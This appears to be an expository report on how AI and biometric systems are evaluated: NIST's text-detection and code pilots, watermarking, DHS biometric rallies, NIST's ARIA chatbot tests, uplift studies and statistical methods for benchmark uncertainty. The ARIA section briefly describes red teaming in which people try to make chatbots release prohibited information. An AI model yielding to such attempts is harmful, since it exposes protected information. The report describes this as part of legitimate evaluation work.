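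Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, counted a detector as beating a generator when its AUC against that generator was above 0.5 and the AI part of its Brier score was below 0.25. Detectors won 52% of these contests in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third. Iyer and colleagues also conclude that detectors generally improved.

The size of the improvement is hard to judge, for several reasons:

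- The definition of a win ignores the human part of the Brier score, so a detector could win while wrongly accusing most human writers.
- Five of the 11 detector teams had left by the third round. If they were the weaker ones, the win rate would have risen without any detector improving.
- The third test set included all 100 human summaries from the second.
- Teams ran their own software and saw their scores on a leaderboard. One team made 92 submissions in the third round, which gave it far more scope for hill climbing than face recognition developers have.

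Lee and Iyer warned that their figures were only descriptive, with no estimate of uncertainty, and might not apply to real uses. They also found that some detector submissions did not appear to be real attempts, including one that gave every text a score of 1. Iyer and colleagues added that the pilot covered only summaries, that it assumed each was wholly human or wholly machine-written, and that some detectors may have learned the habits of these particular human writers. These limits matter because teachers and editors deal with many kinds of writing, much of which people now produce with some help from AI.

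### Scoring code by running it

Generated code also has many correct forms, but a scorer can run it instead of comparing it with a reference. In NIST's code pilot, language models write tests for short Python programs. NIST (2025) prepared 50 specifications, each with one correct program and two faulty ones. A good set of tests passes the correct program and fails both faulty ones. NIST also measures how many lines of the correct program the tests execute.

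One practice problem specifies a program that adds two whole numbers and reports an error if either input is something else. One faulty version calculates *x* + 2*y*. Testing that 2 and 3 make 5 exposes the fault, because the program returns 8, but testing that 4 and 0 make 4 does not. Another faulty version does not check its inputs. Testing it with "abc" and "def" exposes the fault, because Python joins them into "abcdef" instead of reporting an error. Testing it with "abc" and 5 does not, because Python already reports an error when a program tries to add text to a number. NIST's evaluation plan uses "abc" and 5 in its sample test, while its website uses "abc" and "def".

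NIST's *GenAI* page lists two rounds of the code pilot, from July to September 2025 and from December 2025 to March 2026. For the second round, NIST removed ambiguities from the specifications and raised the limit from one submission a day to ten. It had a scoreboard for preliminary results but had not set a date for the closing workshop. The results need caution because contamination is likely, as NIST adapted some of the problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections from 2021. The functions are also probably too easy to separate the best current models, since none has more than 30 lines.

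### Believable falsehoods

The 2026 text challenge adds a third role, the prompter. Prompters write instructions that ask the generators' systems for both an accurate account of a topic and a misleading one that the public would believe. According to NIST's *GenAI* page, detectors can learn from the resulting texts to recognise misleading narratives. Detectors must judge whether AI wrote a text and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. NIST (2026) plans to check these predictions against human readers.

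NIST's February 2026 plan and its website differ on how to score both generators and detectors. In the plan, the ideal AUC for a generator is 0.5, because NIST regards text that looks more human than real human writing as an artefact. On the website, any AUC of 0.5 or less counts as success. The plan also rewards detectors for giving misleading texts low believability scores, which would penalise a detector for correctly predicting that many people would believe a falsehood. The website's rule is better because it rewards predictions that correlate with what readers believe.

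The text challenge is behind schedule. NIST planned to finish the second phase on 30 October 2026, but later moved the trial run to September and October and left the main phases undated. In October NIST listed the challenge as ongoing, although the trial run's submissions were still to come. It listed the 2026 image and audio challenges as upcoming. It had earlier planned an image pilot in which generators would create pictures from written descriptions.

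Academic organisers have moved faster on images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports 511 registrants and valid entries from 20 teams. The organisers measured AUC on images with and without alterations, using 36 kinds of alteration.

### Frontier developers and ageing results

It is unclear whether any frontier model developer entered the pilot, because NIST identified teams only by a code and a type, such as academic or industry. Lee and Iyer wrote that more frontier developers and models would help. The only generator models NIST named were the two it ran itself, and one of them, GPT-4, was almost two years old when the pilot ended.

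NIST's 2026 plan allows it to include frontier models without their developers taking part. Generator teams submit software that NIST runs, and approved systems may connect through NIST to commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. NIST does not offer this option to face recognition developers.

It is also unknown how quickly a detector's result goes out of date. Iyer and colleagues note that detectors are often tied to particular generators and may fail on unfamiliar ones. The pilot did not measure this decline because teams could submit new detectors in every round. To measure it, NIST would have to run an unchanged detector on text from newer models, much as speaker recognition teams ran their 2004 systems on the 2005 recordings. The 2026 rules make this possible because detector teams must now submit their software as well. Until NIST does so, a detection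 score is evidence only about the generators in that test.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer builds into generated content so that matching software can detect it later. Detection doesn't depend on a model's style, so the detector can still work on a new model if its developer keeps using the mark. In images, a mark that the model adds during generation is more likely to survive cropping and compression than one added afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated images have a problem of credibility, not creativity*. NIST's image watermark challenge covers embedding and detection. NIST listed it as ongoing in October 2026 but had not yet published the evaluation plan.

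Frontier developers are already introducing watermarks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported Anthropic's decision in August. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), with a target false alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% if someone changes a quarter of the words. A 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 human-written texts.

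## Testing systems with people in realistic settings

In almost all the tests so far, systems process stored data without anyone using them. Such tests cannot show what happens when a traveller walks past the camera too fast, or when a user misunderstands a chatbot's answer and asks the wrong follow-up question. Evaluators need human participants to study these situations, but testing with people is slow and expensive, and people never behave in quite the same way twice.

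### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometrics is the automatic recognition of people by features such as the face, iris or fingerprint. Specialists in the field distinguish three kinds of test. A technology test runs software on stored data. A scenario test puts volunteers through a complete system in a mock setting. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) quotes the international standards body ISO, which defines a scenario test as measuring end-to-end performance "in a prototype or simulated application with a test crew". An operational test measures a system in service, with its real users.

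Technology tests are the easiest to repeat because the data stay the same. But a collection of photographs contains only the pictures that cameras managed to take, so these tests do not count the times a camera failed to capture someone.

A scenario test records those failures. The organisers know who each volunteer is, so they can tell when a system misidentifies someone. They can also send the same people through every system under the same lighting. But volunteers aren't trying to catch a flight, so they may not behave as real travellers do.

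Only an operational test includes real queues, tired passengers and staff who improvise, but its results are the hardest to interpret. When an airport gate lets someone through, usually nobody independently checks who that person was, so the operator can count delays and rejections but not most of the impostors the gate accepted. Crowds and lighting also change from week to week, so it is hard to compare two systems fairly.

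### The biometric technology rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run scenario tests called Biometric Technology Rallies at a site in Maryland since 2018. *An Investigation of High-Throughput Biometric Systems* (Howard, Blanchard and colleagues, 2018) describes the first task, which was to identify a stream of travellers by face, or by face and iris, without help from staff. Eleven companies took part. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Science Department Holds Rally to Test Biometric Security Systems* reports 364 volunteers and 4,368 trials over ten days, an average of 12 per volunteer.

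A volunteer walks through a station, where the system tries to take a picture, and then rates the experience at a kiosk. DHS measured three things in 2018, as HSToday and Biometric Update reported:

- Effectiveness is the share of volunteers whom the system identifies, counting failures to capture, process or match an image. The goal was 99% within 20 seconds.
- Efficiency is the average time that volunteers spend using the system.
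- Satisfaction comes from the kiosk ratings, and the goal was at least 95%.

Failed captures count against a system, so its effectiveness is roughly the share of people captured multiplied by the share of captured images that the software matches correctly. According to the vendor Gemalto, in an announcement reported by Biometric Update, systems in 2018 captured an average of 65% of volunteers within five seconds, while Gemalto's own captured 99.44%. If the matching software recognised 99.8% of the people in the images, as the best algorithm does on NIST's mugshots, a system with the average camera would identify 0.65 × 0.998 = 64.9% of people within five seconds. A perfect algorithm would raise this to 65%, and a camera as good as Gemalto's would raise it to 99.2%.

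No camera at the rally captured everyone. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), which used the rally's data, reports 3,324 face images of 333 people, taken by 11 systems. One image per person from each system would have been 3,663 images, so about one in eleven was missing.

Later rallies added matching algorithms and supported the same conclusion. In 2019 DHS tested 14 capture systems and 15 algorithms, and four of the algorithms identified everyone using images from one capture system, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing*. In 2022 volunteers walked through in groups of two or four, and the best combination of camera and algorithm identified 97% of them in under two seconds each. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports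 that the camera, not the algorithm, was the main source of error. The high miss rates on NIST's kiosk photographs are consistent with this, but NIST's test cannot measure how often a kiosk fails to take a picture.

The rallies also measure things that tests on stored data cannot. In 2019, only five of the 14 capture systems, all face cameras, met the goal for satisfaction, and four more passed the minimum of 90%, according to Defense Daily. Seven met the goal of averaging under five seconds per person. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that in 2018 DHS also examined how demographic factors affected the time people took. In 2022 DHS also checked privacy and found that the cameras photographed fewer than 1% of bystanders.

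Testing people in realistic settings limits the sample size. If a system identifies 360 of 364 volunteers, its measured rate is 98.9%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 97.2% to 99.7%. A sample this size is enough to tell a good camera from a bad one, but it is far too small to separate algorithms with miss rates of 0.20% and 0.22%, as NIST's mugshot tests do, because each algorithm would be expected to miss fewer than one of the 364 volunteers.

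Results from different years are also hard to compare because DHS kept changing the task. The first rally covered only capture systems, while the fifth, in 2022, added algorithms, staffing needs and privacy, as Biometric Update reported. Keeping the images partly solves this problem. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* ran algorithms from 2019 on pictures from 2018. This turned a scenario test into a cheap, repeatable technology test, but it excluded people whom the cameras had missed.

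DHS has since announced a similar demonstration for identity checks over the internet. It tests separately whether software can validate an identity document, match a face to the document, and tell a live face from a fake. Separate tests make it easier to locate a fault, but an honest applicant has to pass all three steps. If each step accepts 95% of honest applicants and the errors are independent, the whole process accepts about 86%.

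### ARIA: three ways to test a chatbot

Conversation poses the same problem for language models, because a user's next question depends on the last answer. In June 2024, NIST announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to observe what happens when people use such systems. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

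The pilot had three scenarios. TV Spoilers required the application to discuss a series without revealing the plot, a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner required recipes that suited the user's diet and preferences, a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Pathfinder covered travel advice and represented the risk of confident falsehoods, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Harmless subjects let NIST study these failures without exposing anyone to real secrets, but it has not yet been shown that an application that avoids revealing plot details will protect medical records equally well.

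NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- In model testing, each application received a fixed list of prompts, 16 in all. The meal prompts, for instance, ask for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for a person with coeliac disease and for someone with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. It could do so by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information.
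- In field testing, people pursued an everyday goal, such as planning a trip, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

Fixed prompts give every application the same test, but NIST has now published them, so contamination could spoil any later use of the same list. Human testers write their own questions, so there is no answer key to memorise, but no two applications face quite the same test. In biometrics terms, ARIA's field testing is a scenario test, because the testers only imagine that they need the trip. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for operational or certification tests.

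### From conversations to a score

Seven annotators read 508 conversations and answered questions about them, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers in a "measurement tree", whose branches run from single questions up to an overall score. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the method, which can merge user feedback, expert annotation and benchmark results, and supplies open-source code for it. NIST's published scores fit the following steps:

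1. Put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. For each way of testing, take the mean of the annotators' items. Take the median of the testers' items, if there are any.
3. Average these two figures.
4. Use the worst of the three results as the overall score.

For the travel application in field testing, the annotators' mean is 3.06 and the testers' median is 1.67, which gives 2.36. NIST published three examples, each a different application doing a different task:

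| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns with one another. Within the columns, each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. Fixed prompts alone would have made the television application look fairly safe. Its field testers strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but they rated its answers only middling for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, so it may have avoided spoilers by saying too little. The meal application did much worse on NIST's prompts than in ordinary use, perhaps because few field testers made requests like NIST's for food that was "the more raw, the better".

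These scores are fragile. Two annotators made all the judgments of content quality, and one of their items scored almost the same for all three applications in field testing (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42), so it did not distinguish them. NIST chose which questions would count towards the score only after the testing, and a different selection could have changed the results. The pilot score covers only validity and reliability, and it has no stated uncertainty.

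Annotators had difficulty with even the basic question of whether an application had broken its rules. In 964 assessments, they found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and reached no verdict 334 times. NIST then produced a "calibrated" set with 49 violations and 218 non-violations, presumably by getting the annotators to interpret the question the same way. The share of violations among the definite verdicts fell from 29% to 18%. Agreement among annotators may not explain the whole change, because the smaller set may contain different conversations.

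Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. The tree still produces a single number at the top, but that number is the worst of three scores, so it would not change if the meal application became flawless in field testing. Readers therefore need to see the lower branches too. NIST plans to add weights and estimates of uncertainty, and to choose the questions before testing. It had intended to follow the pilot with a much larger evaluation. In September 2026 it published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style test.

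### TEVV-Athlon

NIST took customisation further in August 2026 with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft for organisations that want to evaluate their own systems. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". A system goes through several events, as in a decathlon. The events and a set of tools produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

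*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages of the work: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. For example, a city considering a chatbot for parking permits might first aim to reduce wrong applications without turning eligible people away. It could then choose how to measure both, test the chatbot on old enquiries and with volunteers, and decide whether the results justify a launch.

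The draft contains no standard list of tests. Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this because organisations tend to turn any fixed list into a box-ticking exercise. He also points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He does not consider that two cities that design their own assessments cannot use the scores to decide whose chatbot is better, which they could do under the common task method. The framework suits an organisation that already has a system and a use in mind, but a shared test is still a cheaper and fairer way to choose among many systems.

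### Measuring how much AI helps people

A system's own score does not measure how much better people perform with it. A model may answer 90% of questions correctly and still be little help to people who ignore its good answers or trust its bad ones. Evaluators call the improvement in human performance "uplift". On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and invited comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI of every kind. In March, NIST had already named productivity at work as one kind of uplift worth measuring.

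Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define an uplift study as one that measures AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, typically in a randomised controlled trial. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation, and compare the results.

The status quo is hard to define. If the control group may search the web, they will see AI-generated answers in the search results, and the measured uplift will shrink. If the researchers ban all AI, they compare the new system with conditions in which many people no longer work. A ban is suitable for measuring what AI contributes overall, but an employer deciding whether to replace one model with another should give the control group the old model. In either case, the researchers need to check that people in the control group do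 not secretly use a chatbot on their phones.

The smaller the effect a study has to detect, the more people it needs. Suppose 40% of people complete a task without AI, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 95 people in each group. To detect a rise to 50%, they need about 385, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample. A study needs fewer people if each person does some tasks with AI and some without, since everyone serves as their own comparison, but people may then use what they learned from the AI on the tasks without it.

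The task also has to leave room for improvement. Even an excellent assistant will show almost no uplift if nearly everyone succeeds without it, or if the task is too hard for both groups. Short exercises make large samples affordable, but a gain on a one-hour task may not carry over to a project that lasts a month. Longer tasks are more realistic, but they cost more, participants are more likely to drop out, and the developer may replace the model before the researchers finish. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on the new model within days, but repeating a trial requires new participants.

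## Reporting a benchmark score with its uncertainty

A benchmark score is an estimate. A model that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly might do better or worse on 200 new ones. Its score might also change if it is given the same questions again, because the output of language models is partly random. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that some reports omit error bars and that many evaluations do not say precisely what they measured. An evaluator cannot calculate the right error bar without first defining the quantity being measured.

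In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published a statistical method for benchmarks in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Keller and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a percentage score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the test's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is accuracy on all questions of that kind. For generalized accuracy, they treat the test's questions as a random sample of the larger set. A developer checking whether a new version does better on a fixed test needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer whose staff will ask their own similar questions needs generalized accuracy.

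### One score, three standard errors

An evaluator might ask a model each of a benchmark's 200 questions ten times and find that 70% of the 2,000 answers are correct. If the model always answers a given question the same way, it gets 140 questions right every time and the other 60 wrong every time.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If the evaluator treats the 2,000 answers as independent, it comes to

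√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point.

This figure is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. The repeats provide no information about new questions, so for generalized accuracy there are only 200 independent results:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%, instead of 68% to 72%. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is zero, because another run would give exactly 70% again.

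Most models are less consistent than this. Let *p* be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. The within-question variance *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, and it measures inconsistency. The between-question variance *B* measures how much *p* differs from question to question. With *n* questions and *k* tries at each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(*W* / (*n* × *k*))

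generalized accuracy: √((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*).

The table shows three models that all score 70%, with standard errors in percentage points. *B* and *W* always add up to the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for these models.

| Behaviour of the model | *B* | *W* | All answers treated as independent | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
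| Always repeats its answer | 0.21 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| In between | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Has a 70% chance on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the model in the middle row, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.4 points with ten tries per question. It would be 3.2 points with one try and 2.3 with unlimited tries. After ten tries, an evaluator would reduce the error more by spending money on new questions than on more tries.

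The choice of quantity also affects comparisons. If two perfectly consistent models score 70% and 74% on these questions, the second certainly has the higher benchmark accuracy. How likely it is to score higher on new questions too depends on how many questions only one of the models solves. If the second model solves every question the first solves plus eight more, the standard error of the four-point lead is 1.4 points, and the lead is probably real. If it solves 24 questions that the first misses and misses 16 that the first solves, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

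### Generalized linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. It predicts each answer from the ability of the language model and the difficulty of the question. In a simple version,

ln[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = a_i − d_j, where d_j follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

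p_ij is the probability that language model *i* answers question *j* correctly, a_i is the model's ability, and d_j is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each language model but treats the question difficulties as random draws from a larger population.

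A language model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 2. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance over the whole range of difficulties, which is about 65% if σ is 2.

Some researchers already use such models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses them to account for repeated runs of the same prompt. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers and finds no significant difference between four of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Such a result does not establish that the language models are equally good, because a test may be too small to detect a real difference.

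### Results from 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report* compares the confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gave much wider intervals than necessary, because it includes uncertainty from randomly sampling questions, although the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were valid. Repeated attempts at the questions narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. The estimated accuracies hardly changed.

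The GLMM also estimates how difficult each question is. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. An extreme difficulty estimate can also help an evaluator find a faulty question, such as one with the wrong answer in the key.

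Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much of the variance comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated tries at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent across repeated tries at a question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions to the table task and from adding tries per question to the argument task. A user could also expect taking the most common of several answers to help more on the argument task.

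The narrower intervals depend on the GLMM's assumptions. The simple version assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve and that a question is equally hard for every language model. A benchmark of very easy and nearly impossible questions would violate the first assumption. Contamination would violate the second, since a memorised question is easy only for the model that memorised it, and could produce a narrow interval around an inflated score. Evaluators can check how well a GLMM fits their data, which NIST counts as an advantage because a poor fit may expose a flaw in the benchmark. This check cannot show whether the questions represent the work a buyer has in mind. None of these methods removes contamination, which is one reason for the sealed tests of AI models that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported in July 2026.

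### Draft practices for automated benchmarks

Statistical analysis comes late in an evaluation, after many other choices have already affected the score. CAISI covered the whole process in NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices released on 30 January 2026. It is intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models or AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out three stages:

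1. Evaluators define the objective and select benchmarks that fit it. They also consider the risk of contamination.
2. They design the protocol, write and run the code, track the results and look for bugs. The protocol should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, keep costs under control and, where the objective calls for it, bring out the model's best performance.
3. They analyse and report the results. This includes quantifying uncertainty, considering whether to publish results for individual questions, and qualifying their claims. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

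The draft names the same two sources of variation as the formulas above, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of questions. It also warns that the wording of prompts can shift results in ways the statistics do not capture. If every question includes the same badly worded instruction, all the scores may be too low, and repeating the test will not reveal the problem.

Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. CAISI had promised guidelines on other types of evaluation, and the November draft on uplift is an example.

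### Two objections to the draft

Researchers at Princeton wanted the draft to treat reliability as a separate objective. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts may fail on the same tasks every time (top row of the table above), or it may fail unpredictably on any task (bottom row). A user can assign the tasks an agent always fails to a person, but cannot plan around random failures. If an agent has to succeed five times in a row, the consistent agent does so on 70% of tasks and the random one on only 17%. Yet the consistent agent has the larger standard error for generalized accuracy, so a narrow interval does not show that a system is reliable.

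Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents handled technical failures such as timeouts well but could fail on reworded instructions. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, though errors in the ground truth caused part of this problem. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

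The researchers recommend running each task several times, deliberately varying the wording and conditions, and reporting the worst failures as well as the average. The variance split in AI 800-3 already does part of this, because it separates consistent from random failure. However, it does not measure severity, so it counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as equal errors. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently.

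The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups objected to an earlier stage of the process. NFHA tried out NIST's draft guidance by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods by race. It concluded that the most important decisions concern what to measure, and that a well-run evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody looks for it. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks NIST to include two tests in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. One checks whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or disability. The other checks whether its outputs leave some groups worse off.

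The letter also calls for separate results for each protected group, human review and monitoring after a system enters use. NFHA's staff read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. They warn that an evaluation that uses a language model as judge can stop working when the provider withdraws that model.

There is a strong case for separate results because NIST found gaps in face recognition performance despite good average scores. But separate results need much more data. If an evaluator divided 200 questions equally among ten groups, a score of 70% for one group would have a standard error of about 10 points. Some other requests from the organisations that want separate results, such as mandatory assessments, would be hard to accommodate in voluntary guidance.

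### HiBayES and small samples

The UK AI Security Institute designed *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) for small samples. Some agent tasks cost hundreds of dollars each to run, so an evaluation may yield fewer than 20 results. *HiBayES* uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which are closely related to NIST's GLMM.

"Hierarchical" refers to the structure of the data, in which repeated tries are grouped by question, questions by subject and subjects by broader field. The method shares information between these levels, which statisticians call partial pooling. If a language model scores 70% overall but answers two of four law questions correctly, the estimate for law will fall between 50% and 70%. Partial pooling makes estimates based on little data more stable, but it can also understate a real gap between groups, which matters for the separate results NFHA wants.

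A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible value is before the test, and updates it with the results. The output is a range of values with probabilities attached. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a rule that treats a model as a concern once it answers 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Calling 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous makes little sense when the uncertainty is larger than the difference. It is more useful to report the probability that the model's true success rate is above 25%. If a model solves 9 of 30 tasks and every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, that probability is about 77%, though somebody still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

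Luettgau and colleagues compare HiBayES mainly with t-tests, a simpler way of comparing averages, and several of the advantages they list for it also apply to a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). In their flowchart, evaluators with layered data use an ordinary hierarchical model unless they want to include prior knowledge. The prior is the main risk because it has the most influence when there are few results, which is the situation HiBayES is meant for. The software also needs careful checking, and Luettgau and colleagues rate the difficulty of quality control as high.

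### The international network's guidance

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of government AI institutes, whose members run joint tests. NIST reports that CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations that reflected much of CAISI's own work. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

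*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the January draft of AI 800-2 but addresses outside evaluators who use existing tests. It gives them specific advice on elicitation (adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do) and refers them to the draft for more detail. Tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will inflate that score, so the network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the reported result.

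This protection makes the reported score less precise. With a 200-question benchmark, only 40 to 60 questions would remain for the reported score, and the standard error of a 70% result for a consistent model would rise from 3.2 points to between 5.9 and 7.2. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark does not need such a large share for tuning. With a small benchmark, an evaluator may have to tune less or write more questions.

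The guidance also recommends trying each question several times and calculating, before testing, how many questions the evaluation needs. A model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its computers. Evaluators should also say how they combine the tries. Some count a question as solved if any of five tries succeeds. Under that rule, the random agent that scores 70% on single tries would score 99.8%, while the consistent one would still score 70%.

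The network's only guidance on uncertainty is that results should come with standard errors or intervals. The network leaves the interpretation of results out of scope and does not ask evaluators to choose between benchmark and generalized accuracy. Two institutes following this guidance could therefore report different standard errors for the same set of answers, one of zero and the other of 3.2 points.

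## Public test sites and national laboratories in Europe

At the European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), the maker of an AI product buys tests or advice for that product, whereas most of the evaluations described so far compare many systems on one task. A separate network, the European Digital Innovation Hubs, serves companies that want to try out finished technology before they buy it.

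### Four networks and a chip facility

Each TEF is a network of sites such as hospitals, farms and robotics laboratories, spread over several countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists four:

- TEF-Health covers medical software and robots. EBRAINS, a brain research network that takes part, counts 51 partners, including hospitals, metrology institutes and certification bodies.
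- agrifoodTEF covers farming and food. A company might bring it a robotic tractor.
- AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing and has partners in eight countries, according to SwissCore's *Testing facilities serving EU innovation*.
- CitCom.ai covers energy, transport and other city services. FBK's *Europe launches four large-scale AI test facilities* reports 33 partners in 11 countries, led by the Technical University of Denmark.

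Each TEF has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the four budgets total more than €220 million. Half of the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and half from national or regional governments, other EU funds or the partners, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network. All four TEFs began on 1 January 2023 with five years of funding, according to the European Office of Cyprus. The first services opened in July 2023, and the European Commission (2024) considered the facilities fully operational by March 2024.

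A related facility serves edge AI, which runs on low-power chips inside a device instead of in a data centre. The project behind it, PREVAIL, brings together four research institutes that make and test prototype chips: CEA-Leti in France, Fraunhofer in Germany, imec in Belgium and VTT in Finland. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) lists the facility as still under construction.

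### What a company can buy, and at what price

Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a product in normal use). At level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 8 the complete system has passed its tests.

France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, coordinates the French partners in three of the four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs). It offers to run software on test databases, simulate a device in many environments, and send a real robot over obstacles. It also sells cybersecurity tests, training, and help with writing an evaluation plan.

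Many of the facilities' services are advisory. Of the 16 services that one Italian university provides through TEF-Health, 11 are consultancy, three concern databases, and only two take place in a physical laboratory, according to Politecnico di Milano's *TEF-Health launches its AI services catalogue for healthcare*.

TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* explains that small and medium-sized companies get a discount or, in some calls for applications, a free service. The Commission had originally said they would pay nothing. Larger companies pay the list price. The discount counts as state aid, so the site gives the customer a statement of the discount's value. The customer keeps the rights to what it brings to the tests and what it creates during them.

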